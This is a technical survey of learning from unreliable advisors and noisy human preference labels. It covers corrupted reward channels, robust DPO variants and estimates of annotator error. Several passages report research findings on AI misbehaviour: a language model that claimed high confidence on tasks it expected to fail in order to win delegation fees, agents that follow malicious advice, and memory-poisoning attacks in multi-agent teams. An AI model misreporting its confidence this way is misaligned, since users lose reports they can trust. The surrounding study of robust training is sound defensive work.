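The advisor who mistakes the ghost for a prize is wrong exactly where 500 points are at stake. A liar who wanted Pac-Man to lose could give the same labels. Each label would then be equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them would never change, and a longer record wouldn't help the agent tell the two advisors apart.

Honest mistakes often happen where the stakes are high. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that a teacher who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits can lead the arm into unsafe positions. Confidence is also a poor guide, since people in the sorting study gave their worst advice quickly when they had no reason to doubt it.

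To tell the two advisors apart, the agent needs situations in which they would behave differently. One option is to change the stakes. On a practice board where the agent loses only 1 point for touching the ghost, the misinformed advisor would still praise the step, but a liar interested only in causing large losses would have little reason to. If the misinformed advisor would praise the step 95% of the time and the liar 10%, hearing "right" once multiplies the odds that the advisor is misinformed rather than lying by 9.5.

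The agent could also vary how closely it follows the advice. A mistaken advisor's false beliefs don't depend on how much the agent trusts them, but a liar may wait for that trust before giving bad advice. The agent would have to vary its trust at random, because honest trainers also change their standards as an agent improves. Another test is to compare the advisor's accuracy on secret and announced checks. A misinformed advisor should do equally badly on both, while a liar has a reason to be accurate on the checks they know about.

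An advisor's response to correction may also help the agent tell a mistake from hostility. After seeing a replay of the collision, a misinformed person should change their advice for every position next to the ghost, while a liar might change it only for the position in the replay. But some honest people will not believe the correction, and a liar can pretend to have learned from it.

A liar can pass any of these tests by giving good advice whenever it might count, which limits the harm. When Ghasemi and Crowley let simulated adversaries adjust their lies to regain influence, the adversaries reduced their bias almost to zero. Such tests may therefore be better at keeping a hostile advisor honest than at identifying one.

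### When the motive matters

For a single decision, the agent needs only the probability that the advisor's label is false in this state. The advisor's motive matters for what the agent does next. The agent can safely reverse a misinformed advisor's labels about the ghost while the false belief lasts. But a liar who notices the reversal can mislead the agent again by telling the truth. When the motive is unclear, it is safer to set Ĉ to 0.5 in those states. The agent then loses the information it could have gained by reversing the labels, but the advisor can no longer steer it. The people running the system also need to know the motive, because they can explain the game to a misinformed advisor but should remove a hostile one.

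*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how a strategic advisor can benefit from this uncertainty. In its model, an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. The user doesn't know how honest or how able the agent is, and sees the outcome only after delegating.

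Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium of the two-period game. If users expected honesty, they would attribute a failure after a "high" report to bad luck on a promising task. An agent with a low chance of success could therefore claim a high one without damaging its reputation for honesty.

A language model put in the agent's place claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Its reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if the user understood exactly how the model reported, because the reports no longer contained the information the user needed.

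### If the reward is false too

Most of these defences need a check that a hostile advisor can't influence, usually the agent's own rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn when its rewards may be false too. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading.

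Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards and corruption from the start. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value. The mirror world's corruption function cancels the change, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The robot therefore can't tell from the rewards it observes whether the false one is for the shower or for baking cakes.

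Limiting the number of states with corrupt rewards may not be enough to protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states, where the agent can move freely and most states offer reasonable rewards. An ordinary agent can still miss nearly all the available reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true ones. With 100 risky states, the worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

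This is why Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, who cite the result, assume that REPaIR has a correct reward function. If someone could inflate the reward of bad episodes, REPaIR would keep false praise given in those episodes and reverse correct criticism.

An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a false reading against. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can learn about one state from another, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose the agent's observations are corrupt in at most q states. It can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at least three of the observations, a majority, are correct. Stories about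 human behaviour, or careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory, could meet these conditions.

The conditions suit faulty sensors better than mistaken people, because a sensor that fails in the shower may work in the kitchen, while a person with a false belief keeps it in both rooms. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and faulty evaluations probably need different assumptions. Adding advisors can replace adding viewpoints, but only if the liars remain a minority. Ghasemi and Crowley's method can work even when most advisors give false advice, because its trusted facts act more like a safe state.

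Without richer evidence, an agent can limit its losses by choosing at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, because the single highest reward may be false. Everitt and colleagues' bound on average regret per step is about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, and 0.19 if at most 1% do. The bound assumes that the agent can stay in any state it chooses and that high rewards are common.

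### Limiting the harm without a verdict

Other methods assume a limit on the amount of false feedback and guard against the worst case within it. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each label before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner knows only the maximum number of flips. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) lets an attacker change a fraction ε of the data in any way. Its bound on the resulting loss grows with √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles the bound. Both methods also cover honest mistakes, but their guarantees no longer hold if the designer sets the limit below the actual amount of false feedback.

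Incentives can encourage honesty in advisors who want influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who exaggerate their reports, for example about traffic, to gain weight in a platform's decisions. The platform later learns the truth from road sensors and adjusts each worker's weight. Under the paper's adjustment rule, honest reporting is a worker's best strategy, and the platform's total regret over T rounds grows with √T. If the platform instead uses weights from expectation-maximisation or the median report, regret grows in proportion to T. The rule relies on workers valuing their future weight, so it may not deter someone who needs only one lie to succeed.

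Advisors may also misreport their preferences to get a policy they favor. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that one such advisor among k can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that removes every incentive to misreport can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. Their compromise uses the median of advisors' estimated preferences, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Under further assumptions, it leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each advisor supplies more data.

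Language-model agents can often recognise bad advice but follow it anyway. *Under the Influence* tested six models on navigating websites, choosing online deals and merging code. The models rated advised actions from −1 to 1, giving malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Without advice, they completed about 71% of tasks. The success rates below apply the reported average changes to that baseline.

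| Protection | Malicious advisor | Helpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning that advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the models did almost as well with a malicious advisor as with a helpful one, mainly because they used little of either's advice. When the advice differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows it only if trust in the advisor, λ, exceeds the agent's estimated ability, τ. Trust starts at 0.5, and one piece of good advice rated v raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v². At τ = 0.7, the rating must be about 0.9 before the agent follows the first suggestion. An honest mistake lowers λ as much as a lie with the same rating.

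Some loss of good advice may be unavoidable. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that in repeated games, a player can't, in general, guarantee both nearly the best result when advice is correct and no regret when it is wrong.

When learning agents advise one another, each can also judge its peers by the results of their advice. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents learned to ignore untrustworthy peers even when following bad advice did not lower their short-term rewards. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work that used differential privacy against malicious agents that gave false advice. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single contribution can change the outcome much, which limits each advisor's influence without identifying the malicious ones.

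*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead tries to find the malicious members of a team of language models from their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The attacks copy the style of ordinary messages, so they are hard to detect from wording alone. In some attacks, an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, and the agent's reasoning then spreads the error to its teammates. The detector treats this agent as malicious, although the agent may only be repeating what is in its memory.

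## How is annotator error modelled when language models are trained on preferences?

To train a language model on human preferences, a developer asks annotators to read a prompt and two answers and choose the better answer, then trains the model on thousands of these choices. The developer seldom has an independent way to check them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that mathematics and code usually have a correct answer to compare with, while most tasks that annotators judge do not. The annotator is an advisor in the sense used so far, and ε, the probability of a reversed choice, replaces 1 − C.

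### From choices to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. Each agent fitted a reward function to the contractors' choices and learned to maximise it.

The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every clip or answer a reward r and predicts that people prefer A to B with probability

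σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B

This is the earlier model of human choice with its coefficient set to 1, so the reward gap d is the log-odds that people prefer A. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% prefer A. A neural network called the reward model learns these rewards by minimising −log σ(d) over the recorded choices, where d is here the gap in favour of the chosen answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model (usually the same model before this training).

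*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. With the penalty in place, the best policy π gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), where π_ref is its probability under the reference model. Solving for r gives β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's:

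d = β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

The developer can put this gap straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the choices. For example, if β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, then d is 0.69 and the formula predicts that 67% of people prefer A.

### What flipped labels hide

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people may disagree when two answers are close, but they almost never do when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people have some constant chance of error, however obvious the choice. They assumed that 10% of responses were random. Half of those would be right by chance, so this amounts to ε = 0.05, or C = 0.95.

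In the general label-flip model, people would prefer A with probability p if they made no mistakes, and each choice is reversed with probability ε. The share of recorded choices for A is then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.90 and ε is 0.2, q is 0.74. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so the apparent reward gap is less than half the true one.

| True preference for A | Recorded preference (ε = 0.2) | True reward gap | Apparent reward gap |
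|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The answers stay in the same order, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. The apparent gap cannot exceed log((1 − ε) / ε), no matter how good A is. Here that limit is log 4, or 1.39, which is also the weight that Advise gives a single label at C = 0.8.

The uneven shrinkage makes it possible to estimate ε without a separate check. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 99% prefer A to C. With ε = 0.2, the recorded shares are 74%, 74% and 79%. Without flips in the model, rewards that fit the first two shares predict 89% for the third, so only a model that includes flips can fit all three.

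As with C, estimating ε requires an assumption about whether annotators are right more or less often than chance. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) restricts ε to below one half and estimates it on comparisons held out from the reward model's training data. A flexible reward model can fit mistaken labels, so estimating ε from the training data gives too low a value.

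### Smoothing the labels or undoing the flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways to correct DPO for flips. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell had named in 2023, smooths the labels by treating each choice as partly a vote for the other answer:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

On a single labelled pair, widening the gap d always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. The conservative loss is smallest when σ(d) = 1 − ε, which gives a gap of log 4 when ε = 0.2.

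Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the label flips. If 74% of the choices across many similar comparisons favour A, conservative DPO trains the model towards a probability of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 0.64. That is further from the true 0.90 than the uncorrected 0.74, because smoothing has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time.

Robust DPO, the correction that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it. If ℓ(A) is the ordinary loss for a label favouring A, and ℓ(B) the loss for the opposite label, a recorded choice of A contributes

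[(1 − ε) ℓ(A) − ε ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, this is 4/3 of ℓ(A) minus 1/3 of ℓ(B). If the correct label is A, the annotator records it 80% of the time and records B otherwise, so the average loss is

0.8 × [4/3 ℓ(A) − 1/3 ℓ(B)] + 0.2 × [4/3 ℓ(B) − 1/3 ℓ(A)] = ℓ(A)

The ℓ(B) terms cancel, so on average the model trains as if nobody had flipped a label, but with more random variation. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the learned policy's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. To keep the same accuracy, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

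The proof assumes that the developer knows ε. The table shows each method's target preference for A when the true preference is 0.90 and the true ε is 0.2.

| Assumed ε | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | No finite reward gap |

Robust DPO corrects only part of the error if the assumed ε is too low, and overcorrects if it is too high. If the assumed ε is at least 0.26, the share of choices that went to B, the reward gap grows without limit.

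With robust DPO, underestimating the annotators' accuracy (assuming too high an ε) is riskier than overestimating it, whereas the opposite was true for Advise. When ε is too high, robust DPO attributes more of the disagreement between labels to annotator error, and so infers a stronger preference from the same labels.

### Putting the flips into the prediction

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, leave the labels alone and change what the model predicts. Apart from a constant, their loss is

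−log[(1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d)]

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers has this form, as does the loss in Deep Policy Shaping. Over many similar comparisons, this form has the same target as robust DPO, but it treats individual labels differently. Suppose the model is already 95% sure that A is better (d = 3). The table shows how strongly one more label pushes the gap in that label's direction when ε = 0.2.

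| Loss | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Flips in the prediction | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Under ordinary DPO, a label that contradicts the model produces a gradient 20 times as large as a label that agrees with it, so mistaken labels have an outsized influence. Robust DPO reduces that ratio to 3.4 while increasing both gradients. The loss used by Wang and colleagues also has a ratio of 3.4, but it keeps both gradients small. This protects a model that is right about A from mistaken labels, but a model that is confidently wrong will learn just as little from correct ones.

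Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate ε is harmless as long as the assumed value is below 0.5, but they assume that everyone would choose the same answer if nobody made a mistake. Suppose 60% of people prefer A for good reasons and 40% prefer B. If 20% of choices are then flipped by mistake, 56% of the recorded choices favour A. At an assumed ε of 0.44 or more, the loss pushes the model's probability that A is better towards 100%.

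### How much flipped labels harm a trained model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the harm from wrong preference labels on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, corrupted its choices at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the corrupted choices. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the model's outputs after training to its outputs before training.

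Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The formula for robust DPO may explain why most of the damage occurs at high noise levels. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy rises sixfold between no noise and 30%, then quadruples between 40% and 45% alone. A large dataset is more likely to cover the first increase than the second. Stronger penalties for diverging from the reference model did not generally help, and more dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, made results worse.

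Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They reversed 40% of the choices and set ε in robust DPO to that rate. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 out of 1, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, standard DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. These conditions suited the method, because the flips were random and the researchers had removed close comparisons.

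Wang and colleagues used newer models and real preference datasets, in which they flipped some additional preference labels. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.2-3B after preference training against the same model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
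| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Flips in the prediction | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Conservative DPO barely differs from DPO, which fits the calculation above. The methods that undo flips lose much less when the researchers add noise. Their large gains on summaries without added flips are weaker evidence of annotator error, because IPO did just as well there. IPO pulls every reward gap towards a fixed value and has no parameter for mistakes. DPO may therefore do worse partly because it widens reward gaps without limit, which would hurt it even if every label were correct.

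The added flips also come on top of mistakes already in the data. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 40% would leave 44% wrong.

### Errors in some comparisons, or from some annotators

A single ε spreads mistakes evenly over the dataset. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give each comparison its own error term, δ, and predict the recorded choice with probability σ(d + δ). A penalty of λ × |δ| keeps most of these terms at zero. For a given reward gap, the best value is

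δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0)

The term is positive only when the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the method flags every label that differs from the reward model's prediction. At λ = 0.9, it flags only labels to which the reward model gives a probability below 10%. A flagged label still affects training, but the size of its gradient with respect to the gap cannot exceed λ.

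Under further assumptions, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards can be about as accurate as with clean data, even if someone deliberately picked which labels to corrupt to do the most damage. The proof requires that the number of wrong labels not greatly exceed the number of separate rewards to learn. If a constant 20% of labels are wrong, the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset, and the bound on the error stops shrinking. The guarantee therefore covers a few severe errors but not the uniform flips for which robust DPO was designed.

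In tests with Llama-2 7B, the method raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are plausible but not large. On summaries, removing doubtful comparisons and training again did equally well (62.6%) but took twice the compute.

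Another option is to predict mistakes from the text. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from features such as the length of the answers, since long answers are harder to judge. But length can affect both an answer's quality and the chance that annotators misjudge it. If annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, their choices alone don't show whether longer answers are better or annotators are mistaking length for quality.

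Huang and colleagues model each annotator, using Dawid and Skene's method to estimate how often that person chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true answer. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The other, from HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't record who made them, so Huang and colleagues treated the six positions in the list of annotations as six people.

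The average reliability was 0.65 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. These are not values of C, because guessing among three options would score 0.33 and a wrongly declared tie is not a reversal. Most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The method also reclassified many apparent preferences as ties, raising the share of ties from 12% when every annotator counted equally to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2.

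Huang and colleagues then removed the ties and gave the remaining comparisons more weight when reliable annotators agreed. A unanimous comparison counted about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split between equally reliable people. With DPO on MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons that annotators said they were least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

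### How often are annotators wrong?

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier studies, counting a label as noisy if it disagreed with a reference such as an expert's choice. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the rates were 19% to 37% for people and 15% to 34% for AI annotators. AI annotators also disagreed with the reference on 22% of Reddit summaries and about 41% of comparisons in a dataset from Meta. These figures are from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the AI annotators of 2026.

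Annotators can disagree because their preferences differ, so their disagreement rate is not an estimate of the error rate ε. When 90% of people truly prefer A, two annotators who never make mistakes still disagree 18% of the time. If both have an ε of 0.2, they disagree 38% of the time. Errors in the reference labels also affect the disagreement rate. If an AI annotator disagrees with human labels on 28% of comparisons, and 20% of the human labels are mistaken, the AI's own error rate is about 13%, provided their mistakes are independent. If the AI and the humans tend to make the same mistakes, the AI's error rate is higher.

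Figures related to annotator error vary widely even for a single dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, which has over 170,000 dialogues. According to figures that Gao and colleagues collected, AI annotators disagreed with about 30% of its labels, but this includes the AI's mistakes and honest differences of opinion. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε between 0.1 and 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1, the lowest. Bukharin and colleagues' method gave only 1.2% of comparisons a positive error term, but this share depends on λ, which the researchers tuned. None of these figures measures how often the annotators chose an answer they would have rejected on reflection.

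### When errors are not random flips

Annotators probably make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts this, so it causes less trouble than one might expect. If careless annotators choose as though every reward gap were half its real size, the learned rewards are also halved but keep their proportions, and a developer can compensate by halving the penalty β. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, mistakes concentrated on close comparisons did about as much harm as the same number of random flips.

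Mistakes on clear comparisons can do serious harm. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on preferences and reversed only the comparisons with the largest differences in true reward. For a four-legged robot, ordinary training achieved 88% of the return possible with the true reward when 6% of the labels were wrong, but only 21% when 25% were wrong. Their own method raised the 21% only to 26%. The language models of Gao and colleagues tolerated a 25% noise rate well. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an average ε is a poor guide to the harm when the mistakes fall on the most informative comparisons.

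Annotators can also share a bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common biases, which are that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and 70% of annotators choose a long, confident and false explanation over a short correct one, so that ε is 0.7 for this comparison. Robust DPO with an assumed ε of 0.2 would treat the minority's choices as errors and raise the preference for the false answer from 70% to 83%. Conservative DPO does not undo flips and would lower the preference to 62%, which is an advantage when the majority is wrong.

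Two recent experiments tested biased label flips. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the chance of a flip depended on the length of the answers. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a method that models noise explicitly, did worse than ordinary DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrated flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. Its method had the lowest error of those compared, but at a flip rate of 40% no method could recover people's true preferences.

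An AI annotator that labels a whole dataset can spread one bias through all of it, and a judge with the same bias can hide the problem. Most of the win rates above come from language models, and a judge biased towards long answers will give a model higher scores for having learned the annotators' bias towards length.

Finally, annotators can disagree without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories and finds that most disagreements come from vague prompts or differences in style. For example, one annotator may want a short answer to a vague question while another wants every possibility covered. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds differing values as a reason. If 75% of choices favour A, everyone may prefer A and make mistakes a quarter of the time, or a quarter of people may prefer B. A flip model with ε =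 0.25 assumes the first explanation, and so trains the language model to ignore any minority who prefer B.

Some choices may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, especially questions about values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out as random flips would, though it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

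Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators the same question again, at another time or in other words. Answers that were random slips or improvised opinions should often change, while genuine preferences should mostly stay the same. This test measures repeatability, so it would not detect a misconception that annotators share, or that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". A developer has to ask annotators how they understood the question to find that difference in interpretation.
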